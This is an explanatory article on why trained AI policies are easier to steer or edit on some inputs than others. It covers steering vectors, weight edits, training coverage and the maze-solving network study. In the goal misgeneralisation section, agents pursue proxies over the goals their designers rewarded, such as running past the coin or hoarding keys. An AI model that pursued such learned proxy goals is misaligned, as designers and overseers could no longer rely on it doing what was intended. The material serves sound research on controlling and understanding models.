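# Why a trained AI system is easier to control on some inputs than on others

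## What it means to control a trained policy, and where

Controlling a trained AI system means changing what it does after training has finished, usually without training it again. The two most studied techniques are steering, which changes the numbers a neural network computes while it runs, and weight editing, which changes a few of its stored parameters. With either technique, the same intervention can redirect a system on some inputs and do nothing, or do harm, on others. In 2023 researchers found that a maze-solving network was easiest to redirect near the route to the corner where its reward had always been in training. This suggests that, in general, control works where training was thorough. Testing this idea requires defining "control" and "thorough", because each has several meanings and the answer can depend on which is used.

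### Policies and how they learn

A policy is a function, here always a neural network, that takes what a system observes and returns probabilities over its next actions. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy that receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of a maze and returns five probabilities, for up, right, down, left and doing nothing. A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the text before it.

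Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored parameters called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations exist only during a single run and vary with the input.

Training sets the weights through reinforcement learning, text prediction, or both. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the environment returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that preceded more reward than expected more probable. The maze network received a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. In text prediction, the network gives some probability p to the token that comes next, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce −log p. The push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so a token that already has a probability of 99%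 produces almost no learning. Language models usually go through a long phase of text prediction and then a shorter one of reinforcement learning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyse this two-stage scheme mathematically in *The Coverage Principle*.

### Steering and weight editing

The simplest way to get a steering vector is to subtract the activations of one run from those of another. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the informal write-up that preceded the paper, explains this with a network that has one layer of two activations. The activations are (1, 3) on a picture with cheese and (0, 2) on the same picture without it. The difference, (1, 1), is the steering vector for cheese. If the activations are (3, 2) on a later run, with the agent elsewhere in the maze, subtracting the vector gives (2, 1), and the rest of the network continues from there.

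Suppose the last layer adds the two activations and subtracts 3 to get a score s, then computes the probability of heading for the cheese as 1/(1 + e^−s). The score is 2 in the untouched run and 0 in the steered run, so steering lowers the probability from 88% to 50%.

Applying the subtraction to the original picture would give (0, 2), the activations of a maze without cheese. Steering is useful, and risky, only when the vector is computed from some inputs and applied to others. The person steering then assumes that the difference between the "with" and "without" activations is about the same on inputs they never checked.

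In practice, the vector is a difference between two averages. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, take the mean activation over 50 texts that show a behaviour and subtract the mean over 50 texts that lack it. They add the result v at one layer with a strength α, so the activations h become h + αv. A small α has no effect, and a large one makes the text incoherent. Retargeting, which means steering an agent towards a place or object the overseer chooses, can be even simpler. In the maze network, overwriting a single activation with a large number was often enough.

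A weight edit changes the stored numbers. Take a layer that receives (1, 0) when the text is about France and (0, 1) when it is about Italy, and that returns two scores, one for Paris and one for Rome. Its weights W, and the weights W′ after an edit meant to move the capital of France to Rome, are:

```
W  = | 1  0 |      W' = | 0  0 |
     | 0  1 |           | 1  1 |
```

The edit changes the output for France from (1, 0), which is Paris, to (0, 1), which is Rome. Italy still gives (0, 1). In general, the smallest change to a layer's weight matrix W that makes the layer return v* on input k gives W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk). But the edit also has an unintended effect on a text about both countries, with input (1, 1), whose output changes from (1, 1) to (0, 2). The output changes for any input that overlaps with the edited one, in proportion to the overlap.

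ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats certain layers of a language model as a memory of this kind and inserts one new association by solving a constrained least-squares problem. MEMIT extends the approach to thousands of facts at once. Prompting and further training are also control methods, and designers can build one in from the start. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a control channel present throughout pretraining steered more strongly than vectors added afterwards to comparable open models.

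### Regions and coverage

A region of input space is a set of inputs that share a stated property, such as mazes with the target in the lower half or prompts in one language. The property must be checkable without trying the control method. If a region were defined as "prompts on which steering works", the claim that steering works there would be true by definition.

Coverage is how well training represented a region, and it has three senses. Frequency is how often the region came up in training, signal is how much reward or prediction error it supplied, and variety is how much its examples differed from one another. Inputs or activations unlike any in training are out-of-distribution.

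A very common sentence, such as a copyright notice repeated at the foot of a million web pages, can appear often in training yet provide little error signal and no variety. The network soon predicts every word of it with near certainty, and the copies are identical. A few hundred letters in a rare dialect would appear far less often, but they would produce large errors and no two would be alike.

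The maze network shows another way the senses can differ. The agent started every run in the bottom-left corner, and during training the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block. So the agent passed through the bottom-left in every run and never found a reward there, although the reward at the end of a run still shaped its first moves. Variety was high everywhere, since training used 100,000 generated mazes. The phrase "the bottom-left of the maze" is ambiguous here, because it could refer to the position of the agent or the cheese. Pictures with the *agent* in the bottom-left were extremely common in training, but pictures with the *cheese* there never occurred.

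Chen and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean how much probability a model gives to good responses. This is a property of the model's output, not its training data, and is closer to what the next part calls the baseline.

### Three measures of controllability

Controllability is how far a control method brings about the intended behaviour in a region, compared with the unmodified policy there. Write b for the baseline, which is how often the unmodified policy already shows the behaviour, s for how often it does so after the intervention, and m for the best that any available means could achieve. Then there are three natural scores: the success rate s, the gain s − b, and the share of what is possible, (s − b)/(m − b). With invented numbers for three regions, each score picks a different winner:

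| Region | Baseline b | After control s | Best possible m | Success rate | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 100% | **80%** | 10 points | 33% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 100% | 50% | **40 points** | 44% |
| C | 5% | 30% | 35% | 30% | 25 points | **83%** |

The success rate includes cases where the policy would have shown the desired behavior anyway. For example, a prompt that asks for a summary of an academic paper already produces a formal tone, so a vector for formality appears to work very well there. Fan and colleagues exclude such cases. In the remaining cases, steering succeeded in only about 11 to 23% of attempts on three small models, averaged over all the strengths they tried. That average includes strengths nobody would choose in practice, so it understates what a well-tuned vector can do.

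The gain avoids this problem, but it is an average, so it can hide inputs that got worse. A gain of 20 points can mean that every input improved by 20, or that 60% of them improved by 50 while the other 40% got worse by 25. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) therefore measures the effect on each input separately, subtracting the result without steering from the result with it. Steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, even for behaviours that respond well on average.

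The share is the fairest score in principle but the hardest to compute, because m is rarely known. Researchers instead estimate m with the effect of a strong reference intervention. For the maze network, the reference was putting real cheese on the chosen square, which drew the agent more reliably than any edit of the activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) copied activations from a run that performed the task into all the remaining layers. A steering vector achieved 54% of that effect in one model and 82% in another. They warn that the score can exceed one, since a reference is not a true upper limit.

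All three scores also depend on what counts as success. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a benchmark of steering methods, mean-difference vectors expressed the target concept slightly more strongly on out-of-distribution tests than on in-distribution ones (0.54 against 0.46), so a score based only on the concept would have improved. But the damage to instruction-following grew from 0.38 to 0.67, and the overall gain fell to 88% of its in-distribution value.

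*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter notion of control from control theory. It calls an output reachable if some intervention produces it from one given starting prompt. A system is controllable over a set of outputs only if the whole set is reachable from every starting prompt, or from most of them in a relaxed version. The experiments mostly tested prompting. When asked for stories at a set level of formality, two of three small models could reach every level from at least 90% of starting prompts, but only when the request included five worked examples. The third model could not do so even with the examples. Published examples of steering are often single successful demonstrations, which establish reachability but not controllability.

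### The coverage hypothesis and its rivals

The coverage hypothesis is that, among regions with the same baseline, controllability is higher where training coverage was higher. We can test it by applying the same method to two regions where the unmodified policy shows the behaviour 10% of the time, one common in training and one rare. If the rare region responds as well or better, and this keeps happening across such pairs, the hypothesis is false for frequency. It could still be true for signal or variety, so we have to specify in advance which sense of coverage we are testing. When the baselines match, success rate and gain rank the regions identically, but the share can still rank them differently.

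Matching also has a drawback. Good coverage probably raises the baseline itself, and a matched comparison excludes any improvement in control that comes from the higher baseline. The hypothesis could therefore be false even if the rule of thumb "well-covered regions are easier to control" still held.

This is why the most serious rival explanation is that the baseline probability explains everything. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model steering as a constant shift in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The toy network above behaves this way, since subtracting (1, 1) always moves the score by 2. A shift of 2 in favour of a behaviour raises its probability from 50% to 88%, from 1% to 7%, or from 95% to 99%, which are gains of 38, 6 and 4 points. In regions that training neglected, the behaviour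 may simply start at a low probability, where the same shift adds little. The model predicted held-out behaviour very well (a correlation of 0.98 across five sets of personality questions), but it was fitted to averages over many questions, so it is weaker evidence about single inputs. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar dependence on the baseline in a simplified network, where steering multiplies each token's existing probability by an exponential factor.

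The evidence on weight edits is weaker. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, edited 2,000 facts in each of three older models with four methods. New answers that were less probable before the edit tended to be less probable after it, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.64. The old answer's probability did not predict the outcome. But they measured success by the new answer's probability after the edit rather than by how much the edit raised it, so part of the correlation may only reflect answers that were already probable and stayed that way.

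Another rival explanation is that a vector works best on the kind of input used to build it or choose its strength, whatever the training data looked like. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that ask for a particular style, and their effect dropped significantly when the task was summarising or writing emails. The maze researchers also tuned the strength of their edit by hand on a single maze. This explanation can be tested by building a vector in each region and trying it in the other. If tuning is the cause, each vector should work best in the region where it was built. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) ran such a swap with vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a hint it had received. Where a vector was applied mattered much more than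 where it was built. For one model, vectors from any of the datasets worked on a particular set of science questions, but steering was not consistently effective anywhere else. This is evidence that tuning is not the whole explanation, though it doesn't show why steering worked on those questions.

The last rival explanation predicts the opposite, that heavy training may entrench a behaviour and make the best-covered regions the hardest to change. *LMEnt* (2025) released a set of language models with an index of their training text, which makes it possible to test this directly. The test states a false fact in the prompt (the capital of France is Rome) and checks whether the model repeats it. Early in training, the model did so 58 to 78% of the time. After about one pass through the data, facts had become harder to override if their subject and true answer often appeared together. The model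 was also less likely to repeat the false fact when the subject and the *false* answer often appeared together, which fits poorly with the view that a head start for the new answer makes it easier to install. However, these edits were made through the prompt, and weight edits may behave differently.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction training than a version stopped at 2.3 trillion. According to the paper, longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to modification of any kind, so further training does more damage to what the model could already do. The result is sometimes cited as support for entrenchment, although this sensitivity is nearly the opposite of rigidity.

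## How training fixes behaviour where it gave a signal and leaves it open elsewhere

The coverage hypothesis would be more credible if something in the training process explained it, and the most direct candidate is the learning rule of reinforcement learning. This rule changes a policy only through the situations the policy gets into, and only where its choices affect the reward. The reward does not determine behaviour elsewhere, which can be quite orderly but is a side effect of what the network learned in those situations.

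### The policy gradient

A policy-gradient algorithm moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward J fastest. Apart from a constant factor, that direction is an average:

```
∇J  =  average of  ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s,a)
       over the states s that the policy visits
       and the actions a that it takes there
```

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more reward follows from taking a in s than the policy earns from s on average. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) writes the gradient for language models in nearly the same way. Prompts are the states, whole responses are the actions, and the reward replaces the advantage. This replacement doesn't change the average gradient, because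 the effects of adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt cancel out on average.

A state that the policy never visits contributes nothing to the average. A state that it visits constantly also contributes nothing if every action there earns the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. Correct responses can also be too rare to provide a signal. As Huang and colleagues point out, when every response earns either 1 or 0, the gradient estimated from a batch is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. If one response in a thousand is correct, a batch of 64 contains a correct one only about 6% of the time.

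Suppose a policy chooses between left and right in two regions. It spends 10% of its time in region A, where going right earns a reward of 1 and going left earns 0. It spends the other 90% in region B, where either choice earns 1. It starts with a 50% chance of going right in both regions, and each region has its own parameter, the log-odds of going right.

In A the policy earns 0.5 on average, so the advantage is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. The derivative of log π with respect to the log-odds of going right is also +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. Both products are 0.25, and A makes up 10% of the visits, so A's parameter gets a push of 0.025. The policy spends nine times as long in B, but those visits provide no training signal, so B's parameter gets no push. The push in A also shrinks as the policy learns, falling to about 0.002 when it goes right 98% of the time.

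Real algorithms estimate the average from samples, so B's parameter would drift randomly a little. Many also add a small bonus for randomness. In B, that bonus would be the only systematic influence, and it would keep the choice near 50%. Even the bonus has no effect in a region the policy never visits.

### What carries over to other regions

Neural networks do not keep a separate parameter for each region. Suppose instead that both regions activate a shared feature, such as a visible exit, with strength c. The log-odds of going right are wc + a in region A and wc + b in region B, where w, a and b are weights that start at zero. Only A supplies a push. It moves w and a in the ratio c to 1 and leaves b at zero. If training stops when the policy goes right in A 98% of the time, the strength of the shared feature decides what happens in B:

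| Strength c of the shared feature | Goes right in A | Goes right in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 69% |
| 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |

All three networks earn the same reward in training. They behave differently in B because they encode a feature with different strengths, which the reward does not control. If the rules in B later changed so that only going left earned reward, all three would do badly, and nobody could have predicted this from the reward during training.

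The best evidence that such carry-over is systematic comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two, one after the other. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents had never had to choose between objects during training, so their choices could have been erratic.

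But the choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and the scores predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also kept some attraction to the features of their first goal after training on the second, so their behaviour depended on the order of training as well as its content. The mazes are toy environments, but they make a fairly clean test because the researchers knew everything the agents had been rewarded for.

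### Agents that learned the wrong goal

What carries over from training sometimes amounts to a goal. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this in deep reinforcement learning, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. Their agents typically trained for 200 million steps on generated levels that varied in most respects.

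In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had called for the same actions throughout training, so the training signal never favoured one over the other. The agent did respond to the coin somewhat, since it missed the coin less often than the researchers calculated for an agent that could not see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation to policymakers.

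Langosco and colleagues found the same thing in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The maze network described earlier, which other researchers later analysed, comes from this family of agents. In a second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young usually saw the opposite, although they also trained convolutional networks on mazes. Which feature carries over may depend on details as small as the shapes and colours the designers used.

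An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal is imperfectly correlated with the intended one in training. In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward and it made sense to collect them all. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

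Another CoinRun experiment shows how loosely the training data constrained what the agent learned. The agent's network has two outputs, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The actor learns from advantages computed using the critic's estimates. The critic's estimate rose near the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall while the actor had learned to go right, even though they share most of their network and learned from the same episodes.

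*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma about two goals that have exactly the same best policies in every training situation but conflict in some other situation. If all we know about a training process is that it produces capable agents that do well in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal where the two conflict. The lemma shows that such an agent is possible, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

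An agent is more likely to learn the wrong goal if that goal is easier to learn than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that rely on simpler features or lead to reward more often, as collecting keys does. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer some theoretical support in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Regret is how far a policy's reward falls short of the most it could have earned. Their theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and they observed such stages in a small grid world. If this holds more widely, agents will tend to learn a simple wrong goal first and abandon it only if it loses them reward.

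### How much varied training removes a wrong goal

The obvious remedy is to include training levels where pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin at varying positions within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The original maze agents needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region of increasing size around the corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

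A small share of varied levels is therefore not always enough, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why. In the paper's terms, a level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can reduce reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 2% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so it loses at most 0.02 on average. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible, it can stop at this one.

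They tested this in three grid-world games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from zero to 10% and also training on only distinguishing levels for comparison. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games, one with cheese usually in a corner and one with keys and chests. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish game, as one would expect if the problem is that training stops short of the optimum. These results show no general threshold, so the 2% from CoinRun can't be assumed to apply to other systems.

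Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If an agent heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, its regret is high when the cheese is somewhere else, so it trains more on those levels. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will be within ε of optimal on any mixture of levels it later faces, as long as training could have selected those levels.

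In the corner game, every regret-based method tested produced the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version could edit existing levels to make similar ones and had access to the best possible score on each. It succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

But designers usually don't know the best possible score, so they have to estimate regret from the best score the agent has ever reached on a level. In the keys-and-chests game, this estimate was too low on the distinguishing levels, because they had few chests and the agent rarely got a high score there by chance. As a result, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. If there are no distinguishing levels at all, selection cannot help unless the edits can create some.

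This work is useful for the coverage hypothesis because it separates frequency from signal. The simplest regret-based method trains the agent more often on levels where the choice of goal affects the reward, without adding new kinds of level. In most cases, this was enough to change what the agent pursued.

### Measures of coverage in learning theory

Learning theorists have turned coverage into numbers, mostly to work out how much a learner can achieve with given data. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a fixed record of past decisions and cannot try anything new. The standard measure is the concentrability coefficient:

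```
C  =  maximum over states s and actions a of   dπ(s,a) / dD(s,a)
```

Here dπ(s,a) is the share of steps in which a policy of interest would take action a in state s, and dD(s,a) is the share of the data that records the same state and action. If a state-action pair would make up 20% of the policy's steps but makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 20. If that pair is missing from the data, C is infinite.

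Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the error in estimating how well the policy would do has an upper bound that grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded steps. If C is 20 times larger, keeping the same bound takes 20 times as much data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that if C is finite for the best policy, enough data makes it possible to learn a policy almost as good. If C is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute C exactly from the data, because its definition refers to the best policy, which nobody knows in advance.

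For an agent that gathers its own data, a related question is whether good coverage is achievable. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the lowest worst-case C that any dataset could achieve across a class of policies. A video game with many possible screens but few underlying situations can have low coverability. When coverability is low, an agent can explore efficiently without knowing which dataset would be ideal, given suitable assumptions about the functions it uses to predict reward.

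Another version of C allows for carry-over between regions. Jiang and Xie show that if the learner's predictions are linear in a known set of features, the data need to cover only the directions in feature space that the policy uses. This coefficient can be finite even when the policy visits states that never occur in the data. It would not help in the example with two regions, because B has a feature that A never activates, but it would if B were a new combination of features that had varied separately in training.

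In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) compare how often the best policy visits each state with how often training episodes start there. Their upper bound on the number of training steps grows with the square of the largest ratio between the two, and they prove that ordinary gradient methods can't avoid some dependence of this kind, even with perfect gradients. This is a worst-case result, and the maze agents still learned to cross the maze even though they always started in the bottom-left corner, which makes the ratio infinite.

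For language models, coverage is usually a property of the outputs. The simplest setting is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines a coverage coefficient as the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over responses y from a better policy π*, where π is the base model and x is the prompt. If π* always gives one particular response and the base model gives it 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100.

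Their bound on the shortfall from π* has two parts. The first is roughly proportional to the coverage coefficient divided by N, so it shrinks as N grows. The second grows with √N times the reward model's error, because drawing more samples gives more chances of finding a bad response that the reward model scores too highly. Drawing more samples can therefore improve the result at first and then worsen it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a matching limit for training: in its framework, an algorithm must draw roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient, unless it uses a brute-force search that requires exponentially growing computation.

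Chen and colleagues use a related measure, the share of responses in the data distribution that are at least N times as probable under that distribution as under the model. They prove that keeping this share low is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work with about N samples. In a graph-reasoning experiment, the share sometimes rose during training while the standard measure of prediction error kept falling. The share depends on the true distribution of the data, so in general nobody can measure it directly.

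Huang and colleagues (2026) define coverage more simply, as the average number of samples needed to get a best response. If that number is 50, best-of-1,000 sampling fails to find one at most 5% of the time. Their main result is that training can destroy this coverage even while the reward rises. Suppose a model gives the best response (reward 1) 5% of the time, a decent one (reward 0.8) 80% of the time, and a useless one (reward 0) 15% of the time. The best response has the largest advantage, but training pushes harder towards the decent one because the model produces it much more often. One gradient step of size 1 raises the average reward from 0.69 to 0.71 but lowers the probability of the best response from 5% to 4.8%.

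In the worst cases they construct, this probability becomes exponentially small, and recovering from that takes exponentially many steps. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point does not prevent the drop, but in the settings they analyse, penalising it for moving away from a regularly updated copy of itself does. So a model can lose a behaviour it used to show even in a region with plenty of signal.

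### Why the theorems do not cover steering or editing

These theorems all concern learning from data or choosing among sampled responses, not changing the internals of a trained network. Their coefficients depend on how often states occur or how probable outputs are, and networks that match on both can still differ internally.

Suppose two networks compute the log-odds of going right by multiplying an activation by a weight. One has an activation of 1 and a weight of 4, and the other has an activation of 4 and a weight of 1. Both go right 98% of the time, and every coefficient above is the same for both, including the one based on features, because rescaling the features does not change it. Steering them by subtracting 1 from the activation drops the first network to 50% but the second only to 95%. Editing them by subtracting 1 from the weight drops the first to 95% and the second to 50%.

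## A maze-solving network that is easiest to redirect near its old reward

Networks that behave alike in training can respond differently to the same intervention, so testing the coverage hypothesis requires looking inside particular networks. Mini and colleagues looked inside the maze network and found that it was easiest to redirect near the route to the top-right corner. This suggested the coverage hypothesis, but the finding depends on a measure that is easy to misread and on the agent's existing tendency to go to that corner.

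### Where the agent goes on its own

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze networks of the same design, each with 3.5 million weights. The networks consist mostly of 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. They differed in where the cheese appeared during training, which for network n was a random free square in the top-right n-by-n block of the maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5, which found the cheese in nearly every training maze by the end of training.

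When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes reached the cheese, sometimes the top-right corner, and sometimes neither. To find out what determined this, the researchers ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the five-by-five block and the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. They call the fork where these paths separate the "decision square". The mazes have no loops, so each has at most one.

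The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of the three was larger. Leaving each one out in turn gives an idea of how much it contributes:

| Distance left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
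| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. The other two are strongly correlated (0.89), so each can largely replace the other. In some regressions on a second batch of mazes, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not improve the predictions.

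An agent that had simply learned to collect its reward quickly would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not to the cheese's distance from the corner. The maze-solving network made a four-square detour for cheese in one maze, but in another it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start.

The researchers ran the same regression for every network from n = 3 to n = 15, with about 550 mazes for each network. In every network, the agent was less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner, even for n = 15, although a 15-by-15 block covers more than a third of the largest (25-by-25) mazes.

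These results rule out the simplest version of the coverage hypothesis. In all 5,239 mazes, the cheese was outside the block where it had appeared in training, so every position had a training frequency of zero. The agent still went to the cheese in most of these mazes, but did so less often as the cheese got farther from the corner. Frequency can't explain this gradual decline because it was the same for every position, but how closely a position resembles the training positions might explain it.

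### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that forms a coarse map of the picture, so the layer has 32,768 activations. In channel 55, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They looked through the other channels by eye and found ten more that tracked the cheese.

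A network can compute the position of the cheese without using it, so the researchers tested whether these channels affect behaviour. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is on the same square in both mazes, and should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved when the squares differ.

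The results roughly fit this prediction. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was on a different square, and in 11% when it was on the same square. The 11% suggests that the channels carry some other information too. Another test measured the average change in action probabilities over all the free squares in 30 mazes:

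| Channels replaced | Cheese on the same square | Cheese on a random square |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference for the eleven channels but not for the random ones. However, the eleven channels had a larger effect than the random ones even when the cheese was on the same square, which would be unexpected if the eleven carried only its position. The researchers suspected they had picked unusually influential channels. They also noted that an average over all squares can hide large changes at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

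The effect also depended on where the cheese was in the other maze. If the cheese was near the old reward, the agent went there. If it was in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues redirected the agent by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point corresponding to the chosen square, and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Real cheese normally produces about 0.6 there, so the edit was roughly nine times as strong. The agent often walked to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese, but it sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores cheese.

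To compare target squares, the researchers used the normalised path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

```
P  =  (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(1/n)
```

Here p1 to pn are the probabilities the policy gives to each move on the shortest path from the start to the target. If a path has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.29 and its fourth root is about 0.73. Taking the root puts long and short paths on the same scale, so a path with a probability of 0.8 at every step scores 0.8, however long it is.

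On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. The score is better suited to comparing squares than to judging how reliable the edit is, because it is not a success rate. If each step of a 20-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk the whole path without a wrong move about once in 6,000 attempts. At 0.695, it would do so about once in 1,400. The agent may arrive more often than this, because real paths mix near-certain steps with improbable ones and it can recover from a wrong move.

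Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the researchers concluded that parts of the network other than the eleven channels they had found must also respond to cheese.

They also made a heatmap of a maze by colouring each square by its score. The high scores cluster around the route from the bottom-left start to the top-right corner. To measure this, they counted how many steps each square was from the route in 100 mazes and edited the seven channels they considered most effective. The average score was about 0.9 on the route, fell below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away, and then levelled off at around 0.2. The averages for the most distant squares are noisier because only large mazes contain them.

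A score of 0.2 on a long path means that the agent goes wrong almost everywhere off its usual route. Suppose a path has 10 steps along the route, each with a probability of 90%, followed by 30 steps off it. For the path to score 0.2, the steps off the route must have a probability of about 12% each, which is below the 20% expected from choosing randomly among five actions. A single missed turn would barely lower the score. A 40-step path with one step at 5% and the rest at 90% still scores 0.84. So the edit also fails beyond the junction where the agent should leave its usual route, and an agent placed farther along the path to the target would probably turn back.

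The researchers got a similar impression from watching the agent. In one maze they examined closely, the edit worked reliably in the top half and less well in the bottom half. When a reader asked about the corners of the largest mazes, Mini and colleagues guessed, without measuring, that they could send the agent to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

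### Vectors that push the agent towards the corner

Mini and colleagues also tried steering vectors at the same layer. For each maze, they computed a steering vector for cheese with the agent at the start, then subtracted it at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly headed for the corner. Adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector was not just damaging the network.

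Adding the cheese vector did almost nothing. If the vector represented a general attraction to cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture. Adding the vector would then signal cheese where the network already detects it, so little should change.

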